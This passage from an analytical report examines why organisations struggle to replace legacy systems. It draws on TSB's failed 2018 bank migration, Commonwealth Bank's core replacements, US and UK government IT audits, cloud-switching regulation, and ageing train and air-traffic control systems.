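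On Monday customers tried to log in about 900,000 times. Only about 10% of attempts on internet banking succeeded, while the success rate on the mobile app rose from about 65% to 80% during the day. Customers' attempted payments failed 48% of the time on the app and 59% on the website. Many people telephoned instead, but configuration faults had left only about a quarter of the planned telephone lines working. Callers who reached the queue waited about 90 minutes, and 70% gave up. Others went to the branches, where the new software was also crashing and staff had trouble with cheque readers, printers and the machines that identify customers by their cards.

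TSB's telephone service and branches, the obvious fallback for a broken website, depended on the same new platform. TSB had prepared for up to 50% more calls, and its incident guides covered only the first 48 hours. The Financial Conduct Authority reports that the bank would not have gone ahead if it had thought an incident on this scale possible.

The digital services improved considerably after four days, but some faults lasted into June, and TSB did not return to normal operation until 10 December. By April 2019 it had received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress. In December 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority fined it £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million, a total of £48.65 million after discounts for settling.

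Redress and fines were the smaller part of TSB's costs. *TSB board lacked common sense before IT meltdown* (YourMoney.com) put the total at £330 million, including compensation, fraud losses and other expenses. *TSB Bank facing heavy criticism after investigation into IT meltdown* (City A.M.) gave a figure of more than £350 million, taken from the bank's accounts. Both articles appeared before the fines, which bring the total to roughly £380 million to £400 million.

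By Sabadell's estimate, the move would have taken nearly two and a half years to save as much as the failure cost. Another year of testing would have cost TSB about £160 million in lost savings, less than half the cost of the failure. This comparison is rough, because it assumes that the savings would have started at once and that a year of testing would have prevented the failure. But it suggests that TSB underestimated the value of waiting, even on purely financial grounds.

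In an independent review commissioned and published by TSB (2019), the law firm Slaughter and May concluded that neither the platform nor SABIS had been ready, and criticised the choice of a single cutover. TSB disputed several of the findings, but its chairman told BBC News that the bank had decided to take direct control of its computer operations (*TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*).

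### Leaving again

TSB is now preparing to change platforms again. Santander UK bought TSB from Sabadell on 30 April 2026 for £2.65 billion plus an adjustment of about £213 million, according to TSB. Santander UK's *TSB has now become part of the Santander group* gives the timetable. The High Court is due to consider the legal transfer of the business on 15 February 2027, and if it approves, the transfer should take effect on 22 March. TSB's accounts would stay on their present systems until the second half of the year, when they would move to Santander's.

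Economía Digital's *Santander UK inicia el proceso para transferir el negocio de TSB* (2026) reports that the move will be gradual and take place late in 2027. If Santander keeps to this plan, TSB will have spent less than ten years on the platform it moved to in 2018.

The second move should be easier in one respect, because Santander's systems already serve a large British bank. Santander also cites its record of absorbing Abbey, Alliance & Leicester and Bradford & Bingley. Sabadell had also migrated banks successfully, but never onto a version of its platform that was still being built.

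### Commonwealth Bank's five years

Commonwealth Bank (2008) announced that it would replace systems it had used for over 45 years. It had already spent two years on research and preparation, and it forecast that the replacement would cost about A$580 million over four years. The German business software company SAP would supply the new core, and the consultancy Accenture would help install it.

The bank began with a new savings product for people buying a first home, which gave the new core real customers without moving any old accounts. Next it transferred 53 million customer records and connected the core to the branch tellers' system and internet banking. It then moved 1.2 million term deposits, which hold money for a fixed period and so see few transactions. The 10 million ordinary retail accounts came next and were on the new core by March 2011. Business accounts and loans had not yet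 been moved.

To reduce risk, the bank kept its internet banking and the screens its staff used to serve customers throughout this work. If a balance looked wrong, the bank could look for the fault in the core or its connections, whereas TSB's engineers had a new website, new branch software, new telephone systems and a new core all failing in the same week.

The programme ran late and over budget despite being phased. Finextra's *CBA extends core banking deadline by one year as costs skyrocket* reports that the bank added A$150 million in 2009 to include two subsidiaries, and later extended the programme by a year and raised the total to A$1.1 billion. That total is 90% above the first estimate and about 50% above the estimate that included the subsidiaries.

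The programme's completion date depends on what counts as complete. The bank declared it complete in October 2012, after moving all its retail and business customers' deposit and transaction accounts. A few months later it was still transferring commercial loans, according to iTnews' *CommBank IT services expenses rise to $627m*. Commonwealth Bank (2013) told its shareholders that it had completed the work in the financial year ending in June 2013. By any of these dates, the programme took roughly five years from its announcement. Banking Day's *CBA on the IT edge* reports six years of spending and 1,500 people.

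The bank did get a more reliable system. Its serious computer incidents fell from 400 in the 2007 financial year to 67 in 2013, and those that significantly affected customers fell from 48 to 1, according to the bank's figures in CIO's *CommBank reports huge drop IT system incidents*. The improvement can't all be attributed to the new core, because the bank was already reorganising its technology department when the programme started.

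### A single cutover that worked

In October 2025 Commonwealth Bank replaced its core system again. It moved from the SAP software installed in its first programme, which ran on mainframe equipment on its own premises, to a newer SAP product on Amazon's cloud service. This time it used a single final cutover. The bank's *Align, focus and believe* (2026) describes how it prepared.

The project took 18 months, after several years of evaluation. The bank allowed itself at most eight hours for the cutover, although other organisations of similar size had needed more than 30. It planned three dress rehearsals and held five, and 54 teams took part in testing. During the cutover, the core was fully offline for three hours. A separate layer of software kept the bank available to customers, so somebody buying petrol at 3 a.m. could still pay.

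The bank published this account to advertise its success, and an outside investigator might have found more trouble. But the move did happen, and it shows that a single cutover need not go as badly as TSB's. The bank was moving between two products from the same supplier, and it already understood the rules in its old core, which it had installed only about 15 years before. TSB, by contrast, was leaving another company's platform for one that had never run a whole British bank.

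That makes me doubt the simple lesson that banks should always move in phases.

 

A bank can learn how a new system behaves under real use before everybody depends on it by migrating in phases or by rehearsing the move, as Commonwealth Bank did five times. TSB did neither for the parts that failed. The few services it had moved early were simpler than those that followed, and in its practice incidents it assumed that engineers would fix everything within a few days.

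### The price of leaving

Both banks left their core systems, so neither was entrenched in the strict sense, but their cases show how expensive and risky replacement can be. Commonwealth Bank could easily afford it. The project cost A$1.1 billion over five years, or about A$220 million a year, which is 3% of the A$7.1 billion profit that iTnews' *CommBank declares core bank overhaul complete* gives for 2011–12. TSB was much smaller and made a pre-tax loss of more than £105 million in the year it switched systems. A bank of TSB's size without a wealthy parent might decide from the same figures to keep its old system.

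TSB could not have stayed on Lloyds' systems indefinitely, because its contract with Lloyds would have run out in 2024. A bank that owns its old core system has no such deadline and can put off replacing it every year. Commonwealth Bank's technology chief, who was promoting his own programme, said in 2008 that all large financial institutions had legacy systems but few had the courage to replace them.

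TSB also risked more than the money it lost. The Prudential Regulation Authority was concerned that customers might lose confidence in a recently established bank and withdraw their deposits, which could have threatened the bank's survival. TSB survived, but its directors could not have known beforehand that it would.

TSB's first week also gives a rare view of what an emergency stop at a bank might look like. The failure was much milder than switching off the core, because the ledger was intact and the underlying payment systems were working. But the telephone lines and branches were overwhelmed within a day of the website's failure, and the bank had no old system to return to.

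## Audits and surveys: how common lock-in is and what it costs

The cases of TSB and Commonwealth Bank can't show how many other organisations are stuck. To count them, researchers would have to ask organisations which systems they want to remove, then check some years later which are still running. The closest to this are American government audits, which weren't really meant to provide such a count. Most other figures measure something easier to find, such as the age of a program or the number of customers who changed supplier last year.

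### Eleven federal systems

The 11 systems that GAO judged most in need of modernisation in 2025 are about 23 to 60 years old and cost about $754 million a year in total to operate and maintain. They process taxes, manage defence contracts and help run dams, among other things. The 24 agencies GAO asked planned to spend about $83 billion in 2025, or 79% of their technology budgets, on keeping existing technology running. It is uncertain how much of that goes to legacy systems, because the White House budget office doesn't require agencies to identify their legacy investments.

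Some agencies regularly replace the hardware but keep the programs. The Defense Department's contract system is 60 years old, but its oldest hardware is two years old. One of the Treasury's tax systems runs on machines that were six months old when the Treasury described them.

GAO also checked whether the agencies' plans gave milestones, described the work and explained what would happen to the old system. Three of the 11 systems had a plan that did all three, six had an incomplete plan and two had none. Agencies had therefore not fully worked out how to retire eight of the old systems, and they had already started modernising seven of those. An agency that starts a new system without a plan for switching off the old one may end up running both, as the manufacturing site in the theory section did. The Internal Revenue Service has the same problem on a larger scale. By December 2023 it had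 identified 107 legacy systems for retirement, and the Treasury's inspector general found that 105 of them had no specific decommissioning plan.

GAO's method slightly overstates how often systems lack plans, because it gave a system five extra points for not having one. The selected systems scored 51 to 60 points and no other system scored above 48, so a missing plan could have been enough to put a system on the list.

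Officials mostly blamed a lack of money. The Defense Department wrote a plan in 2015 but never carried it out because other projects took priority for funding. The Department of Health and Human Services moved its completion date from 2030 to 2035, also citing funding. Officials have an obvious reason to blame funding rather than their own management, but their explanation fits the earlier calculation, in which a manager with a short time horizon never finds removal worth paying for.

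### What became of the 2019 list

GAO did a similar review in 2019, when the agencies named 65 systems, and has since followed up on them, so the 2019 list is more useful than the new one for judging how often organisations escape lock-in. By February 2025, the agencies said they had modernised 28 of the 65 systems (43%), were working on 34 and had not started on 3.

The agencies' own dates show that they had finished modernising five of the 28 systems before GAO published its list in June 2019. They modernised 23 of the other 60 (38%) in five years and eight months. At that pace, modernising half of the 60 would take about eight years.

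The ten systems that GAO considered most critical in 2019 did worse:

| Agency | System's age in 2019 (years) | Position in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | 51 | Unfinished, expected 2028 |
| Health and Human Services | 50 | Unfinished, expected 2035 |
| Education | 46 | Unfinished, expected September 2025 |
| Social Security Administration | 45 | Unfinished, at least two more years |
| Transportation | 35 | Unfinished, expected 2026 |
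| Office of Personnel Management | 34 | Finished September 2024 |
| Interior | 18 | Unfinished, expected August 2027 |
| Small Business Administration | 17 | Finished April 2023 |
| Defense | 14 | Finished in fiscal year 2020 |
| Homeland Security | 8–11 | Unfinished, no date |

None of the four systems that were over 40 years old had been retired. The theory of rising removal costs would predict this, but ten systems are too few to establish a pattern, and Homeland Security had not retired the youngest of the ten either.

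These figures probably overstate how many systems the agencies removed. The agencies reported their own progress, and GAO counts renovating an old system as modernisation, as well as building or buying a new one. The Social Security Administration reported completing one modernisation in January 2025, yet the same system, by then 43 years old, was among the 69 that agencies named for the 2025 review. The agency may have named it before the work was finished.

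A new system can also preserve much of the old one. For *The Legacy Problem in Government Agencies*, Alexandrova, Rapanotti and Horrocks (2015) surveyed people in public bodies, mostly in the United States and Britain, about replacing legacy systems. About 43% said that a lot or almost all of the old features carried over into the new system, most often because the organisation wanted to keep its procedures as they were. Only 36 people completed the survey, and they were self-selected through an online invitation, so this is weak evidence that some organisations replace the software but remain tied to the habits that developed around it.

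### The systems that left no trace

Any list of old systems still in use leaves out the ones that organisations removed easily. Judging all old systems by those that remain is *survivorship bias*.

Suppose a government installs ten systems every year. Five are easy to remove and last 5 years each, and the other five are hard to remove and last 45. After 50 years, an auditor who lists everything still running will find 25 easy systems and 225 hard ones. So 90% of the systems on the list are hard to remove, although only half of those the government installed were. GAO's lists over-represent hard-to-remove systems even more, because GAO asked each agency for its worst three.

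Tracking the systems on the 2019 list over time corrects part of this, because GAO chose the group before counting how many left it. But those systems had already outlasted many others, so the 38% applies to the hardest cases in the federal government, and an ordinary office system probably has much better odds.

### What delay costs, and what removal saves

GAO has also reported on system replacements that were delayed or failed. The Department of Education kept one student-aid system longer than it had planned, at an estimated cost of at least $26.5 million. The Department of Veterans Affairs has tried four times since 2001 to modernise its health records system. It abandoned the first three attempts, and the fourth, which began in 2017, had reached six medical centres by the end of 2024. The Federal Aviation Administration considers 105 of its 138 air traffic control systems unsustainable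 or potentially unsustainable. Once planned, investments to replace such systems can take an average of more than 12 years to complete.

The savings from replacing an old system are less certain than the costs. Congress set up the Technology Modernization Fund to help agencies replace old systems. As of December 2023, agencies expected 24 of its projects to save about $756 million in total but had saved only $14.8 million, or 2%. Many of the projects may save more later. Still, officials have good reason to discount promised savings, which makes keeping an old system look more sensible.

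GAO wants Congress to require agencies to plan for their most critical legacy systems, but reported in February 2026 that Congress had not yet acted. In April, House members introduced a bill that would require each agency to list all its legacy systems and draw up a five-year plan for them, according to CGI's *Modernizing federal enterprise* (2026). CGI sells technology services to governments and would probably gain from such a law.

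### Britain's 28%

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) estimates that 28% of systems in central government departments were legacy in 2024, up from 26% the year before. The review drew on a survey of more than 500 leaders in 120 public bodies. Individual central government organisations gave figures from 10% to 60%, and police forces from 10% to 70%.

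The 28% is a rough estimate, because central government has no comprehensive record of its legacy technology and about 15% of the people surveyed could not estimate how much they had. The review also states that the number of legacy systems rose by 26% in a year, while their share of all systems rose only from 26% to 28%. Both could be right if the total number of systems grew by about 17%, perhaps because departments found systems they had not listed before. Alternatively, the 26% increase may be a mistake for the previous year's 26% share.

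In May 2026 the Government Digital Service postponed its work to build a fuller picture of legacy technology from June to the autumn, according to the update log of its *Understanding our digital systems* page.

The review is more informative about why old systems stay. Half of those surveyed said their organisation frequently spends money budgeted for dealing with legacy systems on something else. The agency that licenses drivers and vehicles, for example, had to divert funds to keep up with new policy on electric vehicles. The department estimates that legacy systems often cost three to four times as much to maintain as modern ones, and gives the tax authority's COBOL contracts as its example. An organisation that puts off the work for a year therefore has less money for it the next.

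### Asking the banks

Banks have no equivalent of GAO, so most figures about them come from surveys by companies that sell research, advice or software.

Crisil Coalition Greenwich's *Even AI can't take down the mainframe* reports that 13% of respondents plan to phase out and decommission the mainframe, and another 13% plan to move all their software off it. Greenwich, a financial research firm, interviewed 15 technology professionals at banks in North America, Britain and Europe between December 2025 and February 2026, so each 13% is two people. Even if Greenwich had picked the 15 at random, two out of 15 would be compatible with a true share of about 2% to 40%. The article names no sponsor.

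The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave. Executives described the mainframe as reliable and told Greenwich that a bank can move to the latest model over a long weekend without rewriting its programs. Senior executives at the largest banks preferred to move only about 5% of their applications off it each year, so moving all of them would take 20 years. Some of them may be making the best of a system they can't leave, but engineers who have watched a machine work for decades may simply like it.

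A bank can also leave its mainframe without replacing its core system, by moving its forty-year-old program to a rented computer and keeping the program's rules unchanged.

Computer Weekly's *UK banks still run software code written more than 60 years ago* reports on a survey of 200 British banks by the consultancy Baringa. Half of the banks rely on software that only one or two employees at or near retirement age understand, and another 31.5% depend on one or two younger people. Some 16% use software from the 1960s, and almost 40% maintain code from the 1970s.

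The 200 were probably people rather than banks. McGibbon (2025), a partner at Baringa, writes in *Legacy Tech Infrastructure Remains a Challenge for Banks* that the firm surveyed 400 British and American leaders at financial institutions with at least $500 million in annual revenue and assets under management. If half were British, they would be the 200, and several could work at the same bank. Baringa's *Legacy tech, lost loyalty* (2025) makes the same mistake by reporting executives' answers as percentages of banks.

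The wording also differs between McGibbon's article and the full report. In the article, 67% of leaders said that a failure of their oldest technology would be "catastrophic", whereas in the full report 67% think their entire technology would fail if the oldest systems stopped working. These are different claims, because a bank might find the loss of its payments system catastrophic even if every other system kept running.

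Baringa sells advice to banks on changing their technology, so it stands to gain from alarming answers. It also asked about the oldest code anywhere in the institution, which might be a forgotten reporting program. The finding about staff is the most relevant here, because a bank that relies on one person who understands a system will struggle to replace that system as well as to run it. None of the figures measures how many banks wanted to remove a system and couldn't.

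SaaScada's *Hidden Costs of Legacy Tech* (2025) puts British banks' spending on managing and maintaining their core systems at £3.3 billion a year, or 24% of their technology budgets. SaaScada sells core banking software, and it surveyed 150 "innovation leaders", whose jobs give them a reason to favour new systems. A new core would also need maintenance, so only part of the £3.3 billion is the cost of lock-in.

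### The 95% of cash machine transactions

Articles about old bank software often claim that COBOL handles 95% of cash machine transactions. The Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk (2025) repeats this claim in a report on the Baringa survey and adds that COBOL supports 80% of in-person banking. Readers could easily mistake both numbers for survey findings, but Baringa asked executives about their own institutions, so their answers could not have measured cash machine transactions worldwide.

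The claim is much older than the survey. Many articles that repeat it credit a 2017 Reuters graphic. Reuters did not inspect the world's cash machines either, so any measurement must come from an earlier source. Without that source, nobody can tell which countries the figure covers or how old the data already was in 2017. The figure may be roughly right, but it has not been established.

Even if the 95% figure is accurate, it does not measure how hard the COBOL programs would be to replace. A cash withdrawal passes through the machine, the bank that owns it, a card network and the customer's own bank. The figure is believable if it counts every withdrawal that relies on at least one COBOL program anywhere along that route.

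### Cloud customers who stay

The evidence on vendor lock-in is better because regulators can demand information from suppliers. British customers spent £10.5 billion in 2024 on cloud services, which let them rent computing power and storage from a supplier's data centres instead of owning machines. Fewer than 1% of customers change provider each year, according to the *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. By comparison, 36% of bank customers polled by Baringa had changed their main bank within five years, or about 7% a year.

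The switching rate counts customers who move from one provider to another. A company that keeps its existing work with Amazon and gives a new project to Google is instead using several clouds. The CMA found this to be more common than switching, though still unusual among small and medium-sized customers. Large customers who use several clouds tend to spend most of their money with one.

The CMA blames two kinds of barrier. The commercial one is the *egress fee*, which a provider charges for transferring data out of its cloud. The CMA found that these fees weigh most heavily on smaller customers and those with a lot of stored data. As a hypothetical example, at 5p a gigabyte, a customer with a million gigabytes would pay £50,000 to take everything out. That is 1% of a year's cloud spending for a retailer that spends £5 million, but three months' worth for a film archive that stores the same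 amount of data and spends £200,000. A customer that uses two clouds together may also pay each time data moves between them.

The technical barrier is that providers' services work differently. A program written for one may need rewriting for another, and staff have to learn the new provider's tools. The same specialised investment ties a bank to its core supplier.

A low switching rate can mean that customers are content or that they are trapped. If eight of a market's 1,000 customers leave each year, the rate is 0.8% whether ten wanted to leave and two gave up, or 300 wanted to leave and 292 gave up. Many cloud customers told the CMA that the costs of moving or of using several clouds outweigh the benefits, which could be true in either case.

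The CMA therefore relied on other evidence too. Amazon and Microsoft each have 30% to 40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in Britain and the European Economic Area, and for years both have earned returns well above their cost of capital. Satisfied customers alone would not explain these returns, because rivals should be able to win business by charging less unless something keeps them out. As an illustration, the CMA said that British customers would be overpaying by about £500 million a year if prices were 5% too high, but it did not estimate the actual overcharge.

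Amazon and Microsoft opposed the inquiry before it began, according to Computer Weekly's *The CMA anti-trust investigation into AWS and Microsoft explained*, and rejected its conclusions, arguing that competition was already strong. Some of the CMA's findings support them. Prices for some services have fallen, and customers praised the quality and innovation on offer. The CMA also decided that discounts for committed spending do not harm competition and that free credits for new customers do not harm it at present, though critics had attacked both practices. Egress fees have become less of an obstacle to leaving since early 2024, when Google, Amazon and Microsoft began waiving them for customers who leave entirely, but they still matter to customers who want to use two clouds at once.

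The inquiry recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let it impose rules on each company. The CMA chose a quicker route. It held talks with customers and the two companies, described in its *Actions on cloud and business software*, and then accepted voluntary commitments, according to Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*. It can still use its formal powers if the commitments fail.

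### Laws that give customers an exit

The European Union has gone further by writing exit rights into law. Its Data Act, adopted in 2023, has applied since September 2025 and covers cloud services from rented storage to finished software. A provider can require no more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. It then normally has 30 days to help move the data and must keep the service running meanwhile. If meeting that deadline is technically impossible, the provider can take up to seven months, and the customer can also ask for longer. Afterwards the customer has at least 30 days to retrieve its data. Until January 2027 providers may charge only what the move costs them, and from then on they may not charge for it.

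The Act reduces the obstacles to switching that a supplier controls, such as fees, notice periods and awkward data formats. It does much less about other obstacles, such as the work of rewriting the customer's programs and retraining its staff. Providers of basic infrastructure must take reasonable steps to help the customer get comparable results from the new service, but the Act does not require anyone to do that work. Providers may also charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early. For a bank whose core system took five years to replace, a 30-day transition period is useful mainly because the bank can extend it.

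The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. It requires each firm to have a strategy for leaving any outside technology supplier that supports a critical or important function, without disrupting the firm's business or harming its clients. The firm must identify alternatives, plan how to transfer the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house, test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically. The contract must provide for a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service.

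It is too early to know whether the Data Act makes customers more likely to leave. The CMA's switching figure describes Britain before the Act applied, and the ban on switching fees does not begin until January 2027. A rise in switching after that would be good evidence that the fees had been holding customers back. If switching stayed below 1%, that would mean either that customers are content or that the cost of rewriting their software matters more than the fees. A regulator would have to ask customers to find out which.

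DORA is harder to judge from switching figures, because a firm with a good exit plan may never need to use it. The best evidence would come from tests in which a firm moved a live service to its alternative and ran it there for a while. Such a test costs money and could cause an outage, so firms have reason to prefer a meeting where managers talk through the plan. A supervisor who reads the minutes can confirm that the firm has a plan, but not that its staff could carry it out.

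## Engineering records: control systems in plants and transport

An industrial control system opens valves, drives motors and sets railway signals, so an error can cause an explosion or a collision. Nobody can reverse that the way a bank can correct a wrong balance the next day. Switching the system off may not prevent the accident, because the physical process can carry on without it.

### From sensor to valve

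A chemical plant might have a tank in which a reaction gives off heat, and which has to stay at 80°C. A *sensor* measures the temperature. A *controller*, a small computer built for this work, compares the reading with the target, called the *set point*, and calculates how far to open a cooling-water valve. An *actuator*, here a motor, moves the valve. The sensor then measures the result and the cycle starts again. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes, according to NIST.

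The calculation can be simple. The controller might hold the valve 40% open at 80°C and open it another 5 percentage points for each degree above that, so the valve is half open at 82°C. An operator watches the temperature on a screen and can change the set point. A large plant has many of these *control loops*, and the output of one may be the set point of another.

If somebody switches the controller off and the valve closes, the liquid starts to warm. With five tonnes of watery liquid in the tank and a reaction giving off 350 kilowatts, the temperature rises by about one degree a minute. If the liquid becomes dangerous at 95°C, the staff have 15 minutes, or somewhat less, because most reactions speed up as they get hotter.

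An operator could probably control this tank by hand, but not a loop that makes a correction every few milliseconds. NIST accepts that some processes need automatic controllers because people cannot act quickly or consistently enough. Withdrawing the controller's function then means giving up the process, however many people the plant hires.

### Why plants keep old controllers

Office computers typically last three to five years, while NIST gives 10 to 15 years for industrial equipment, and sometimes longer. A plant may therefore buy three generations of office computers while using the same controllers. Many industrial systems also run on operating systems that their makers no longer update. The long life is partly a strength, since a controller that holds a tank at 80°C doesn't need new features.

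Replacing a plant's control system usually means stopping the process, and many plants run continuously. These plants have to plan a stop days or weeks ahead, and long stops may be years apart. A plant that closes for two weeks every four years and needs 30 days to replace its controls can do the work in one stop and lose 16 extra days of production, or spread it over three stops, which takes eight years from the first to the last. By then the first new controllers could be more than halfway through their working lives.

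Safety approval adds to the work. Engineers approve a particular combination of hardware and software after testing how it behaves, and if either changes they may have to test it again, which NIST calls revalidation. An office can install a security update in an afternoon, but engineers at the chemical plant would first have to check that the updated controller still opened the valve in time under each fault they had originally tested. They might reasonably decide to leave a known security flaw unfixed. A controller from a different maker would need the full set of tests.

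The plant may also depend on a single supplier for support. NIST warns that a plant can lose that support by installing other firms' software without permission. If the supplier closes or drops the product, the plant loses its source of parts and much of the expertise.

Finally, a new controller has to work with the existing machinery. If it sends signals that 200 old valves can't use, the plant must replace the valves or fit 200 converters. Converters are cheaper, but they add parts that can fail and that engineers will have to account for at the next replacement.

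### San Francisco's floppy disks

San Francisco's Muni Metro trains run partly on the street, where drivers control them by sight, and partly in tunnels, where an automatic system controls the trains, signals and switches. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) installed this system in the Market Street subway in 1998, using 1980s technology designed to last 20 to 25 years, according to SFMTA's *Train Control Upgrade Project* page. The software still runs on floppy disks.

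The cable that carries messages between the system and the trains is at least as much of a problem as the disks, which have attracted most of the publicity. It is slower than a dial-up modem, easily damaged and in the way of maintenance crews, and SFMTA can't extend it to the streets. Manufacturers have stopped making some of the system's parts. The agency's project manager has described asking other transit agencies for spares and even searching eBay, according to the local news site SFBay.

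The agency started planning a replacement in 2018 and hoped to stop using floppy disks by 2028, but the pandemic delayed the work by a year and a half, according to BGR's *San Francisco's Muni Metro Still Runs On Floppy Disks*. It now expects to replace the subway system by 2030 and finish the whole project in 2034, 16 years after planning began.

Cost alone does not explain why the agency kept the old system so long. In 2019 and 2020, it compared replacing the system with continuing to maintain it. Replacement would cost only about 10% more up front, according to SFMTA's *Train Control Upgrade Project (Phase 1)* (2025), an application for state funds. Maintaining an old system is also expensive when its parts are scarce and worn out.

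But SFMTA relies on outside grants for about 85% of its capital budget, and train control competes with other urgent repairs. Its *FY27-FY31 5-Year Capital Improvement Program* (2026) allots $496 million to the project over five years, a fifth of all planned capital spending. The agency also has a $5.5 billion repair backlog, and its unfunded priorities include subway track and a tunnel more than 100 years old.

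The whole project will cost $700 million. SFMTA's *Train Control Upgrade Project Progress Update* (2025) divides the budget as follows:

| Item | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Contract with the supplier, Hitachi Rail | 207 |
| Project management and engineering | 110 |
| Testing, training and support for operations | 108 |
| Installation | 99 |
| Contingency | 79 |
| Network equipment and systems integration | 57 |
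| Consultant | 40 |

The supplier's contract accounts for 30% of the total, so a rival offering the same equipment at half the price would cut the project's cost by only about 15%. Every train also needs a new on-board computer. SFMTA has chosen a design that requires more rewiring now but should make the trains cheaper to maintain. To avoid another search for spares, the agency has arranged for Hitachi to support the new system for 20 years, according to GovTech's *S.F. Muni OKs $212M Technology to Replace Floppy Disks*.

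SFMTA will start on the streets, where there is no automatic system to remove, and apply what it learns there to the subway. Commonwealth Bank similarly tried out its new core banking system on a new savings product. As of September 2026, the San Francisco project was in detailed design, and work to replace the subway system was due to begin in 2028.

The agency told its directors in November 2025 that it could keep the old system running until 2030. If the old system failed completely, which the agency considers unlikely, the new one could not enter service before 2029, even if rushed. A complete failure in early 2027 could therefore leave the subway without automatic control for two years. The agency has repair and service plans for several kinds of failure, and its drivers control trains by hand on the street every day. In the tunnels, however, the old system handles 30 trains an hour,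 and drivers working by sight would probably manage fewer.

### A router in Arkansas

Air traffic control depends much more on people. Controllers direct the aircraft, but they need radar, radio and a network that links hundreds of sites. Some of their information displays date from the 1980s and use floppy disks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) plans to replace these displays at 435 sites by the end of 2028, according to Engadget's *The FAA is finally phasing out floppy disks from air traffic control*. Tom's Hardware's *US FAA to eliminate floppy disks from air traffic control by 2028* reports that controllers have traditionally tracked flights on paper strips, and that only 27 of the 49 major airports due to receive electronic strips have them so far.

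Scarce parts and growing traffic help make many of the FAA's systems hard to sustain, according to GAO's *FAA Actions Are Urgently Needed to Modernize Aging Air Traffic Control Systems*. Lack of money has also delayed their replacement. Congress provides roughly $4 billion a year for modernisation, but the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told lawmakers that most of it goes on maintaining old systems. "We're putting lipstick on a pig," he said, according to Washington Examiner's *FAA says air traffic control overhaul needs additional $20 billion*.

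Congress added $12.5 billion in 2025, and transport officials are now seeking $50 billion. It is unclear whether that would be enough. According to *US flight shutdown exposes deepening air traffic network crisis* (2026), GAO found in September 2026 that the FAA had no reliable cost estimate for the programme and was working from 11,389 uncoordinated project schedules. The FAA aims to complete the first phase by December 2028.

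The communications network shows how risky it can be to replace a system piece by piece while using it. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, has been replacing its copper lines with optical fibre. On 21 October 2026, one of its technicians failed to install a new router at a site in El Dorado, Arkansas. He tried again on 13 November, not knowing that a fault in the main fibre line was preventing the router from configuring itself properly. Bedford testified that the technician "forced it through", which sent a flood of messages over a backup copper line and across the network, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*.

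The network received a thousand connection attempts every four to five seconds, which destabilised its older equipment. The problem affected 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports. The FAA stopped departures nationwide, and traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. Eastern time, nearly five hours after the problem began. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the stop.

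The companies disagree about the cause. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy and Cisco, which made the routers that the flood overwhelmed, say the two types can work together if they are integrated properly. The maker of the other type says its product performed as L3Harris had configured it, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*. All these explanations are consistent with a failure where old equipment connects to new, which also caused trouble at the manufacturing site in the theory section.

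Many more such joins will follow, because L3Harris expects to convert more than 3,600 routers. It had told lawmakers that it had installed 400, of which only 69 were operational. Duffy pointed out that technicians had done this kind of work thousands of times without such a result, so the risk at any one site is probably small. But if the chance were even one in 5,000 per router, the chance of at least one repeat in 3,200 more conversions would be roughly 47%. The FAA has tried to reduce that risk by going to about 60 similar routers and disabling the function that spread the messages.

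The FAA had to do the work because the copper line was due to be discontinued. It has long wanted to replace L3Harris's network, but The Wall Street Journal reports that an alternative may be several years away. Whatever its contract allows, the FAA cannot in practice leave L3Harris until another network can carry the traffic.

### Keeping the old system going

Owners who can't yet replace a system try to make failures less likely or shorter. SFMTA has bought enough spares for the subway's main control equipment to cut repair time from months to days. It is also extending its support agreement for the old system, and Hitachi is moving its leading expert on that system to San Francisco. The FAA buys some obsolete parts at online auctions and 3D-prints others.

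An organisation that stocks spare parts has to estimate how fast its equipment will fail. Twenty spare controllers last ten years if two fail each year, but only five years if ageing raises failures to four a year. The owner may not notice the increase until much of the stock is gone, when it may no longer be possible to buy more.

NIST recommends protecting old controllers from attack by separating their network from others. A plant can put a firewall between the two, or a one-way gateway that lets readings out but nothing in. Separation matters because old controllers may lack the memory for encryption or other modern protection. It has become harder to maintain as companies connect plants to their office networks to collect data and allow remote repairs. Separation also doesn't prevent failures caused by worn-out parts or mistakes by people authorised to work on the system.

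In its official guidance, NIST acknowledges that many plants run unsupported software and tells owners to assess and manage the risk of each system rather than use the guide as a checklist. This is sensible for a plant where a hurried replacement would be more dangerous than an old controller, but it also gives an owner who wants to put off replacement a respectable reason to do so.

Backup lines are another common protection, and their value depends on whether the lines can fail together. If each of two lines is out of service 1% of the time, and their failures are unrelated, both will be out at the same time for about 53 minutes a year. A shared weakness that disables both for 0.1% of the time adds almost nine hours a year.

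In September 2025, cuts to two fibre cables disabled both the main and backup paths for radar, radio and computers at Dallas air traffic control. The FAA also blamed the contractor, L3Harris, for not ensuring that the backups worked, according to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop at Dallas*. A year later, L3Harris switched a Philadelphia facility to a backup line because of errors on the main circuit, and a construction crew then cut the backup. Airlines delayed or cancelled about 9,500 flights across the country that day.

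### Stopping safely without a replacement

A plant may be able to stop within minutes even if it needs eight years to replace its controllers. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear plants typically have a *safety instrumented system*, a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. The chemical tank might have a second thermometer, and when it reaches 90°C, the safety system opens a second cooling valve and shuts off the supply of chemicals. If this system is fully independent, it works even when the main controller has failed or been switched off.

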